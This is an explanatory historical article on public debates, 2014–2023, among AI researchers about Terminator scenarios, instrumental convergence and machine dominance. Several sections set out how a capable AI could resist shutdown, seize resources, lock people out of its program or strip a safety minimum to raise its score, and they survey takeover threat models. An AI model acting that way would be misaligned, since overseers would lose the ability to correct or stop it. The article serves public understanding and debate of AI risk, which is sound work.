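# Public debates among AI researchers over Terminator scenarios and machine dominance, 2014–2023

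## The two arguments behind the word "Terminator"

Between 2014 and 2023, several well-known artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and a few scientists and philosophers from outside the field, argued in public about whether intelligent machines might one day seek power over people. They argued on Edge.org (a website for essays and discussions by scientists), in magazines and books, in a long Facebook thread in 2019, and on a stage in Toronto in June 2023. The sceptics rejected the worried side's view that an accidental takeover by machines is a serious possibility.

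Both sides kept referring to James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. A "Terminator scenario" is one in which machines turn on people of their own will. Sceptics usually brought it up to describe what their opponents feared, while those opponents often mentioned it only to say that they meant something else.

### Two claims

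Two different claims were in play, and the debaters often slid from one to the other.

The dominance claim is that intelligent machines will want power over others for its own sake, as some people do. Animals that live in ranked groups also have this dominance drive.

The instrumental claim is that a machine with an ordinary task will have reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources, even if it has no wish to do either. A machine that is off cannot finish its task, and one with more money or computing power can often do the task better. "Reasons" can mean just a ranking of plans here. If a program compares plans by their expected score, and the score depends on its running, it will rank the plans in which it keeps running above those in which it stops.

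The two claims are easy to confuse because both predict that the machine will prevent its operators from switching it off, but they imply different remedies. If the danger lies in a dominance drive, engineers can avoid it by not building one. They may not have to do anything, since it is hard to see how a drive that evolved in social animals would arise in a machine by itself. If the instrumental claim is right, leaving out the drive does not help, because the danger comes from the task.

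Viewers of the films can see Skynet as a machine that hates humanity or as a defence computer keeping itself running. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat. In the sequel, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down, which triggers its attack.

### The vocabulary

An objective function (also called an objective or a utility function) is the quantity that a system is built or trained to maximise or minimise. A car's route planner, for example, might minimise the number of minutes to the destination. Engineers have usually fixed such objectives in advance and assumed that they were right. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls this way of building AI the "standard model". He thinks it will become untenable as systems move into the real world, because nobody can write down an objective completely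 and correctly there.

Value misalignment is a gap between the objective a system pursues and what people want. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, gives the example of a domestic robot whose owner asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot meets the request by cooking the owner's cat. The worry is older than the term. Slides by Russell on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present the phrase "value misalignment" alongside King Midas and a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

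An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. It pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach another goal. For someone who wants to see their sister in another town, buying a train ticket is an instrumental goal. They no longer need the ticket if she decides to visit them instead.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same instrumental goals are useful for achieving very different final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of tax returns. People with very different goals file them because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with almost anything else they want to do.

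The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. A locksmith's skill is equally useful to a householder or a burglar, so you can't tell from the skill which of them the locksmith serves.

### From the chess robot to *Superintelligence*

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the instrumental claim its best-known early statement on 3 March 2008, in a ten-minute talk in Memphis at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The argument applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks or from theorem provers. Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so actions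 that allow the shutdown score very low by its own objective, and it will act to prevent them. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, because more computing power means better chess, and to guard its goal, because a different goal would mean less chess.

Omohundro used the expected utility theorem from economics to explain why a machine would be so consistent. An agent that does not behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function can lose resources and gain nothing. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel, because each leg looks like an improvement. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite its own program would look for such faults and remove them, and so come to resemble the textbook rational agent. There were exceptions, such as a chess robot whose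 objective refers to the internal register that counts its wins rather than to the games themselves. Its easiest way to a high score is to increase the number in the register and stop playing chess.

The word "drive" later caused trouble. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper accompanying the talk, defines drives in its abstract as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition describes default behaviour, which careful design might change. But the talk also compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The reasoning does not depend on that comparison, though listeners may understandably have remembered it better than the reasoning. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled red-faced audience members and hundreds of vitriolic forum posts. Some critics had called the idea "anthropomorphizing", and some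 had said that it applied only to evolved systems. Sceptics raised both objections again in the public debates.

Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests a felt urge that willpower may sometimes resist. People fill in tax returns, for example, without having a "drive" to do so. His 2012 paper therefore uses the term "instrumental values" and separates two theses that Omohundro had not distinguished. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, counters the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would outgrow a foolish goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a machine could have a great deal of it while its only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is only that such a combination is possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose.

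Instrumental convergence lets us predict some behaviour of machines whose final goals we do not know. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. It has a similar reason to acquire resources, and Bostrom extends the point to goals that look modest. Suppose a machine must make exactly 32 paperclips and, having made them, is 99 per cent sure of the count. A second inspection might raise that to 99.9 per cent and a third to 99.99 (illustrative figures). Each check adds less than the one before but always adds something. If checking has no drawback and no other action would help more, a machine that maximises its chance of success will keep checking and keep acquiring the means to check.

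The "no cost" condition matters, and Bostrom attached others. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily may not find the effort worthwhile, and rivals of similar power complicate the calculation. An agent may also cooperate as a means to its goal. A machine that calculates the digits of pi may work peacefully with people while this yields more digits, and stop when it no longer does. Bostrom concluded that, under the wrong conditions, such a machine would have reason to take unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. He added in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

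In 2014 Bostrom presented the case to general readers in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. He argued that such a system would be hard to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals, whatever they were.

### An early warning about human-like machines

Anthropomorphism is the ascription of human traits to something that lacks them. Sceptics would make it their main charge against the worried side, whose own literature had opened with a warning against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher at the institute now called MIRI, drafted a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Oxford University Press published in 2008. The chapter begins by explaining that people predict one another by putting themselves in the other's place. This works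 because human minds are so alike, but it goes wrong without our noticing when we apply it to anything else. Yudkowsky's example is the old pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, drawn by an illustrator who never asked what a giant insect would find attractive.

Yudkowsky also described a second stage of the mistake. When challenged about the cover, the illustrator replies that advanced aliens would surely re-engineer themselves to like soft skin. The illustrator now has an argument for the same human-centred conclusion, and each added step could introduce another human assumption. It is fair to check any chain of reasoning about what machines will do for such assumptions, including the argument about the chess robot.

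The chapter cites as evidence an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects said they believed that God can be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they put God in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. The experiment shows how readily people imagine nonhuman minds with human limits, but not whether a particular argument about machines depends on that habit.

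Yudkowsky's warning applied to hopes as well as fears. A builder who expects a machine to be friendly because friendliness seems natural makes the same mistake as the illustrator, and Yudkowsky thought this form of it was more likely to lead to catastrophe. His position has not changed much. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that AIs will turn on humanity because they resent unpaid work, though they too expect disaster.

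### 2014

Until 2014 few people outside a small circle had met these arguments. That changed within a few months, largely because of two famous men who were not AI researchers. One was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who published a newspaper article in May 2014, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. The world was treating AI, they wrote, more or less as if an alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in a few decades and we had simply promised to leave the lights on. They thought the long-term question was "whether it can be controlled at all". They imagined machines that outwit financial markets and manipulate leaders but did not explain why a machine would do so, so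 readers had to supply a motive themselves, and films already offered one.

Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, named the film when CNBC asked him in June about an investment in the AI company Vicarious. He spoke of a potentially dangerous outcome and explained, "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator" (quoted in Fortune, 2017). He also pointed out that the people who built the AI in the film had not expected that outcome either, which makes the film a story about accidents. In August, after Bostrom's book had come out, Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* repeated both the film remark and the comparison to nukes.

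Two statements from that autumn show how the claims were confused. At a conference in San Francisco in October, Musk imagined a self-improving spam filter that concludes that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people, since people are its source. This is an example of value misalignment, and it involves no malice or drive to rule. Yet Ben Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, introduced the example with Skynet and *The Matrix*, as stories of machines that become sentient and decide to wipe us out, and told readers that Musk thought the fiction might come true. Musk encouraged the confusion. In remarks the same month, reported by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, he called AI probably "our biggest existential threat", meaning a threat of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He also compared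 building it to "summoning the demon", which, unlike the spam filter example, suggests a machine with a will of its own. Before the end of the year, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as quoted in Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016).

The first organised reply came on 14 November 2014, when Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). The site's editor, John Brockman, introduced it with references to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book and invited comments of up to 500 words. Russell and the psychologist Steven Pinker were among those who responded, and they stayed on opposite sides of the debate for years.

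### The debaters

Three of the people below, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, and most current AI relies on it. Employers are also relevant in some cases, since LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng held posts at companies that develop AI, while Bostrom and Tegmark led institutes that study or campaign about its dangers.

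| Debater | Field | Main posts during the debates | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Deep learning | New York University; led AI research at Facebook, later chief AI scientist at Meta | Sceptic |
| Anthony Zador | Neuroscience | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory | Sceptic |
| Steven Pinker | Cognitive psychology | Harvard University | Sceptic |
| Melanie Mitchell | Computer science | Portland State University; Santa Fe Institute | Sceptic |
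| Rodney Brooks | Robotics | Former head of MIT's AI laboratory; co-founder of the robot maker iRobot | Sceptic |
| Jaron Lanier | Computer science | Microsoft Research | Sceptic |
| Andrew Ng | Machine learning | Stanford University; chief scientist at Baidu, 2014–2017 | Sceptic |
| Oren Etzioni | AI | Head of the Allen Institute for AI until 2022 | Sceptic |
| Stuart Russell | AI | University of California, Berkeley; co-author of a standard AI textbook | Worried |
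| Max Tegmark | Physics | MIT; co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | Worried |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | Oxford University; director of the Future of Humanity Institute | Worried |
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | Université de Montréal; founder of the research institute Mila | Worried, from 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning | University of Toronto; Google until May 2023 | Worried, from 2023 |

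## Lanier, Pinker and Russell on Edge.org, 2014–2015

Lanier thought that Musk, Hawking and the enthusiasts who looked forward to superhuman machines were all making the same mistake of picturing a program as a creature. In the talk, he proposed that the biggest threat from AI came from the fact that it did not exist. He used "AI" to mean the story of a new being that will outgrow us. He did not object to the techniques, and had been chief scientist of a face recognition company that Google bought.

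### Priests, translators and drones

Lanier compared the story to a religion. It has an end of days, which believers call the singularity, and a being that will soon hold supreme power and deserves terrified awe. He was most bothered by who profits from it. Organised religions have often disempowered people in the name of a deity while actually benefiting its priests, and Lanier saw the owners of the largest computers as benefiting in the same way.

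Lanier's main example was translation software. For three decades, researchers tried and failed to find a compact algorithm that could translate with little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching phrases in new documents against a huge store of human translations. Because slang and current events change daily, the services need fresh examples every day. They collect these from millions of translators, who are neither aware of this nor paid for it. The translators' earnings fall even though the software cannot work without them. Companies then present their services through personas such as Siri or Cortana, so customers attribute the work of these unpaid people to a clever machine.

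Lanier had a similar complaint about recommendation engines. They learn from choices that their earlier recommendations have shaped, so nobody can tell how much they measure people's tastes and how much they manipulate them. He expected the result to be "mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet".

Even if all this is true, a takeover could still be possible, since a company can underpay translators whether or not some later machine resists shutdown. Lanier addressed takeover directly in a thought experiment in which someone learns to 3-D print small, cheap drones that kill people. In one version, teenagers or terrorists make so many that nobody can find and stop them all. In the other, a program takes over 3-D printers and does the same. Lanier held that the difference hardly matters, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. He argued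 that society has to keep killer drones from spreading even if nobody ever builds an AI, and he thought talk of rogue algorithms was a way to avoid this uncomfortable political problem.

The two versions are the same for the victims, because Lanier stipulates the same deaths, but they differ in how the deaths could be prevented. Police can arrest teenagers or cut off their supplies. In the second version, the program has already got hold of the printers by itself, and the worried side feared this skill at obtaining actuators. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote four days after the talk appeared, makes a related objection in a footnote, that on Lanier's reasoning people would owe their rule over the planet to their actuators and not to their superior intelligence.

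Lanier also pointed out in 2014 that no existing algorithm was good enough to run such a campaign "for the time being", though he did not think this would last for ever. According to Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a blog essay from the same month, none of that autumn's sceptics thought human-level machines impossible in theory, and Lanier considered humanlike machines likely by around 2100.

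### Pinker's alpha males

In the same conversation, Pinker attacked the dominance claim. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, so a machine can be very clever without wanting anything in particular. Pinker traced the wish to rule to natural selection, which produced despots and serial killers by shaping "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". Machines have no such ancestry, so people who expect a superhuman robot to depose its masters must have supplied the motive themselves. Pinker therefore accused their stories of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

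Pinker published this passage twice, with small changes. In the 2014 comment, as *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes it, the projection is "the other problem" with such dystopias, so it was not his only objection even then. He asks there why robots would want to depose their masters, massacre bystanders or take over the world. The second version appeared two months later in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), his answer to Edge's annual question. It omits the bystanders, keeps the definition and the primate, and sets them within a wider argument about safeguards and the slow pace of progress. Pinker also remarks in this version that many "techno-prophets" overlook the possibility of AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone. This remark is hard to reconcile with the definition, because if goals are separate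 from intelligence, AI will not naturally develop along male or female lines, and its goals will depend on how people build it.

Another psychologist, Baumeister (2015), reached a similar conclusion in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*. He argued that living things care what happens because life seeks to sustain itself, whereas a computer did not evolve and does not care whether it survives.

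Muehlhauser replied that he was glad to see Pinker accept the orthogonality thesis. Pinker's view that intelligence brings no particular wish with it is indeed close to Bostrom's thesis that nearly any wish can go with nearly any level of intelligence. Pinker used the idea against people who expect machines to become tyrants, while Bostrom used it against people who expect them to become wise. Pinker concluded that we have little reason to worry, since intelligence brings no wish to rule. MIRI answered that a machine with some quite different wish could still find power useful. Muehlhauser agreed that it would be anthropomorphism to expect megalomaniacal despots. Like Bostrom, he used the example of a machine that calculates digits of pi, and he counted people among the threats it would have reason to eliminate, because they can make nuclear bombs and rival AIs. Muehlhauser (2015) later listed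 such exchanges in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, where he called Pinker's mistake "malevolence confusion" and found it in Andrew Ng's arguments too.

Both arguments have a gap. Pinker explains where one motive for seizing power comes from but does not show that there are no others. MIRI asserts that taking over the world would serve almost any goal a superhuman machine could have. A reader might object that the machine need not be trying to maximise anything, or that a machine that clever would realise what its makers had meant. Muehlhauser mentions both objections and refers the reader to a chapter of Bostrom's book.

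### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell (2014), *Of myths and moonshine*, came after most of the other comments and opens with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, warned that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transmutation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons while crossing a road near Russell Square in London. In March 1939 Szilard split uranium with neutrons in an experiment, switched everything off and went home with little doubt that the world was headed for grief. Brooks had suggested that the gap between an expert's "impossible" and the breakthrough might be centuries, but in this case it was less than a day.

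We can't tell from one such case how often experts err in this direction. Pinker's 2015 answer lists predictions that overestimated technological progress, such as nuclear-powered cars and colonies on Mars. But Russell himself said that the story proved nothing about AI. He thought a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility of disaster was enough to justify taking it seriously.

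He also granted that many of the arguments were bad, especially those in which consciousness and evil intent emerge spontaneously and those that bluntly apply Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The physicist Lee Smolin had complained in the conversation that the worried side seemed to offer nothing but Moore's law. MIRI denied relying on it and cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates for human-level AI were a 10 per cent chance by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. Muehlhauser said that he and Bostrom leaned towards later dates. They wanted work to start early because they expected it to take decades.

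Russell argued that the sceptics were answering the bad arguments and ignoring those of Omohundro and Bostrom, which he reduced to two problems. The first is value misalignment, which is hard to avoid because human values are difficult to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources in order to complete its task. People could perhaps live with either problem alone, because a machine with the wrong objective and no power is a nuisance, and a powerful machine with exactly the right objective would use its power as we wish.

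Russell then explained why even a small mismatch can do great damage. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* of them, will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result even though the machine has made no error.

For example, a delivery company's software might have ten units of effort to divide between speed and safety, with a score that counts only speed, so *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. If *v* units go to speed and *s* to safety, then *v* + *s* = 10 and the score is *v*. An even split scores 5, nine units of speed and one of safety score 9, and the best plan is *v* = 10 and *s* = 0. The score doesn't penalize safety, but each unit given to safety leaves one fewer for speed. If safety took no effort away from speed, it wouldn't affect the score and the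 software might leave it at any level, which is why Russell's claim is correct only with the word "often".

Better software makes the outcome worse. Suppose the program considers only whole units, which gives eleven possible splits, and it tries some at random and keeps the fastest.

| Different splits tried | Average speed | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 |
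| All 11 | 10 | 0 |

Russell was concerned that the mainstream goal of his own field, on which it was spending billions a year, was to improve the quality of decisions whatever the utility function. He thought that any safety left by luck when an optimiser was weak would disappear if it became perfect. He wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and to treat this as part of the job, much as fusion researchers treat containment. He did not want regulation of basic research, which he considered neither feasible nor well aimed.

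### Safeguards and the screwdriver

In his 2015 answer, Pinker addressed a worry very like Russell's, that a system might be so clever at attaining one of its programmed goals, such as commandeering energy, that it disregards another, such as human safety. He found it bizarre to think that roboticists would let this happen. He thought they would build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into table saws and space heaters. Because progress in AI was slow, he argued, they would have plenty of time to learn from each small step, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

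In the delivery example, such a safeguard could be a minimum of three units for safety. The software then chooses seven units of speed and three of safety. This is an improvement, and engineers make many machines safe this way. But if they forgot a third variable, such as quiet streets, the best plan has seven units of speed, three of safety and none of quiet, because a minimum protects only what somebody has thought of. With table saws, people can learn from accidents what they forgot and then redesign the saw. Pinker relied on the same process for AI, so his argument requires that early accidents be small enough to learn from and that people can still make changes afterwards.

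Pinker asked why the machine would ever want to disable the safeguard, and the question led him to discuss the alpha male. The scoring provides another reason, because the minimum lowers the software's score by three points. If the software can remove the minimum, and nothing in the score counts against doing so, then a plan that begins by removing it scores 10 instead of 7. A designer can try to prevent this by limiting the possible actions or changing the score, but leaving out testosterone does not affect it.

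Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, also trusted people to repair faulty AIs. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, the version of his reply to Lanier on his blog, The Technium, he treated bad decisions by AIs as an engineering problem that people would solve by changing the algorithms. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. Muehlhauser countered with the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital faster than any human could react. The case shows that repair can come too late, though the algorithms did not resist it.

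Kelly also doubted that an AI would lock people out of its program. He could not see what it would gain, and thought it might be just as likely to let anyone change the program. MIRI replied that locking the program would protect the machine's present goal, the same reason Omohundro had given for the chess robot. A footnote allows an exception for a machine that strongly trusts the person making the change and expects that person to do it better than it could. Muehlhauser did not believe that a superhuman machine would see people that way. Kelly nearly conceded the main point when he observed that evolution seems to have made human minds hard to reprogram, and that AIs "may need the same self-protection".

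### Thirty-two computer scientists

Nearly 200 people, including Pinker and Baumeister, answered Edge's 2015 question, "What do you think about machines that think?" MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* collects passages from the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. Three of these contributors advised MIRI and one worked there, and they were not selected as a sample of the field, so the number who held each view tells us little, and the range of their opinions is more interesting.

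The AI researcher Joscha Bach shared Pinker's premise that intelligence is a toolbox and that the human desires for self-preservation and power come from primate evolution. But he was still worried, because artificial minds would, at least at first, have the motives of the organisations that use them, and every large corporation and government would have to build such minds or risk extinction. Daniel Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, expected machines to be ambitious and "hungry for power". This sounds like the alpha-male psychology that Pinker objected to, but the value misalignment Hillis described doesn't depend on it. He compared machines to governments and companies. People design these institutions to serve them, but over time the institutions develop goals that never exactly match the designers' intentions.

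A few contributors rejected the premise that Pinker and Bostrom shared. Alexander Wissner-Gross thought intelligent machines would try to keep their future options open, and that destructive behaviour would be "highly unintelligent" because its effects are hard to reverse. Dirk Helbing expected machines to learn that cooperation is beneficial, and suggested it might be better to let them evolve an ethics superior to ours. In both views, intelligence leads to good conduct, contrary to the orthogonality thesis.

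Two of the contributors disagreed about whether machines would try to preserve themselves. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that threatening a machine with execution will have no meaningful effect unless someone has deliberately programmed it to preserve itself. Omohundro repeated his view that most systems will have reason to resist shutdown anyway, and added that they will do better with more copies of themselves. Russell asked in his essay who is to blame when a machine makes excellent decisions in pursuit of a bad objective. AI researchers, like economists and statisticians, had treated the objective as coming from outside the system, so a bad one was not the system's fault. Russell pointed out that nobody would accept this excuse from a person.

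Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, asked what would be required for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. He found four repeating steps. A system must run experiments on the world. The experiments must reveal simplifying structures that make otherwise unmanageable reasoning feasible. The system must then design new algorithms and computing devices, and it must give these offspring the autonomy and resources to do the same. Only the last step seemed dangerous to Dietterich, and he knew of no system that had taken it. His remedy was to limit the offspring's resources, as engineers do every day when they test new devices. He considered the objection that a devious system could persuade people to give it more resources, which he thought made great science fiction. But if operators face the kind of competition that Bach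 described, they may lift the limits without any persuasion from the machine.

Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, doubted that intelligence gives its owner so much power. He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about news from the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was pretty sure that a mind a thousand times faster would also have failed. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, also describes many problems for which no amount of cleverness can make up for a lack of computing power. These are good reasons to reject the idea of an all-powerful machine, but they don't establish whether gaining power over people is one of the problems that greater intelligence can't solve.

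The software designer Kai Krause called the scenario of one large machine overtaking anything "laughable" and blamed Hollywood for it. Like Lanier, he was more afraid of the companies and armies that were already using AI. By then, a program could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks thought that people who saw this wrongly assumed the program could do everything else that a person who gave the same label could do. He compared fears of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives are coming soon. But Brooks did not claim to know how fast research would move. He recalled that deep learning had arrived thirty years after backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, and that many researchers in between had been sure backpropagation had no future.

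## Whether the worry was premature, 2015–2018

Many sceptics saw little need to argue about whether superhuman machines would seek power, because they did not expect anyone then alive to see one built. From 2015 to 2018, much of the public dispute was about when such machines might arrive and whose predictions should count.

### The Roomba and the population of Mars

Brooks had told readers to relax in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published three days before Lanier's talk appeared. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that a machine that meant people harm would need intentions of its own, a deep understanding of human goals, and hands or other tools good enough to outmanoeuvre us. Deep learning supplied neither the intentions nor the understanding. It could pick out pictures of cats without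 knowing what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

His example was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company, iRobot. Brooks thought it perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot then in use. It starts on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and circles over a patch of floor for as long as its acoustic sensor detects dirt. Yet it treats a person like any other obstacle and does not know that people or houses exist. Brooks did not expect faster computers alone to give robots that knowledge. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before researchers at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do. This took a mathematical understanding of stalling as well as computing power.

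Most of Brooks's argument is against malevolence, which the worried side did not predict, but part of it also applies to the instrumental claim. Before a machine can prefer plans in which it stays switched on, it needs some representation of the switch and of the people who might use it, and a Roomba has neither. Brooks (2015) made a similar point in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* about chess programs, which beat every human player without knowing that they are playing chess. They choose only among legal moves, none of which protects the computer, so no chess program of the time matched Omohundro's description of a chess robot that would resist being switched off.

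Brooks had weaker grounds for his estimate of "centuries". He cited work by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of MIRI, who analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. Forecasters strongly favoured dates 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing, which would make his own estimate a guess too.

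Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, made a similar argument in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. He said people might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, but nobody could work productively on the problem now. Ng saw no path from existing software to human-level AI without very different algorithms. Translation systems had been trained on more Chinese and English text than a person could read in a lifetime, but they still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

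In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng wrote that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, so the supply of labels limited progress. Everyone hoped for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning, he wrote, but nobody could predict when it would come. He thought fear of killer AI was leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should have been preparing for job losses. By 2017, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), Ng was complaining that the hype about evil AI whitewashed the problem of job losses. Brooks disagreed with him about job losses. His October 2017 essay, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict* (2017), lists the mass destruction of jobs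 among the things he says will not happen, along with an AI that has values different from ours and tries to destroy us.

Whether safety research can wait depends on how long it will take as well as how far away human-level AI is. If human-level AI is 60 years away and making it safe takes 40 years of research, that research has to begin within 20 years. If it is 300 years away, the research can wait for 260. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) compares AI safety with climate change in this respect. Ng's stronger point was that nobody yet knew what useful research would consist of. His overpopulation comparison also assumes plenty of warning, since a planet's population grows slowly and can be counted. The two sides did not agree that there would be as much warning with AI.

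### Etzioni's poll

In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review, 20 September 2016), Oren Etzioni traced the alarming headlines of the time to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He objected that the book took its dates for human-level AI from four surveys of groups such as participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. The combined surveys put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Etzioni instead asked the fellows of AAAI, the field's main professional association, who are chosen for significant and sustained contributions.

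In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 fellows on Etzioni's behalf, and 80 of them (41 per cent) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the survey had only one question. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
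| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that for 92.5 per cent of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He pointed out that programs could beat people at Go but had not scored above 60 per cent on eighth-grade science tests. The article is more cautious than its headline. Etzioni admitted that surveys have limited scientific value, and he listed the potential risk of superintelligence among valid concerns. Forty-four fellows gave their names, including Hinton, Brooks and Norvig, but the article does not match names to answers. One unnamed fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

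Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, wrote a reply for the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity, whereas Bostrom had. In Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity.

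Dafoe and Russell also found no conflict between the two sets of dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had expected the chance of human-level AI to take more than 25 years to reach 50 per cent. Bostrom states explicitly in his book that his argument does not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Dafoe and Russell wrote that if a catastrophe more than 25 years away does not count, we should ignore climate change as well. Etzioni had complained that pessimists overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors. They compared this to accusing engineers who study reactor meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

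Dafoe and Russell overstated their case in places. They suggested that Etzioni's headline could have read "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", but someone can expect a thing to happen eventually without thinking it inevitable. Their figure for Bostrom's respondents combines somewhat bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, so we cannot tell from it how many of these researchers feared extinction.

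In a short answer printed below the reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and defended the poll as unique data. He did not address the objection that the poll contained no question about danger, and wrote that on the remaining differences "time will tell".

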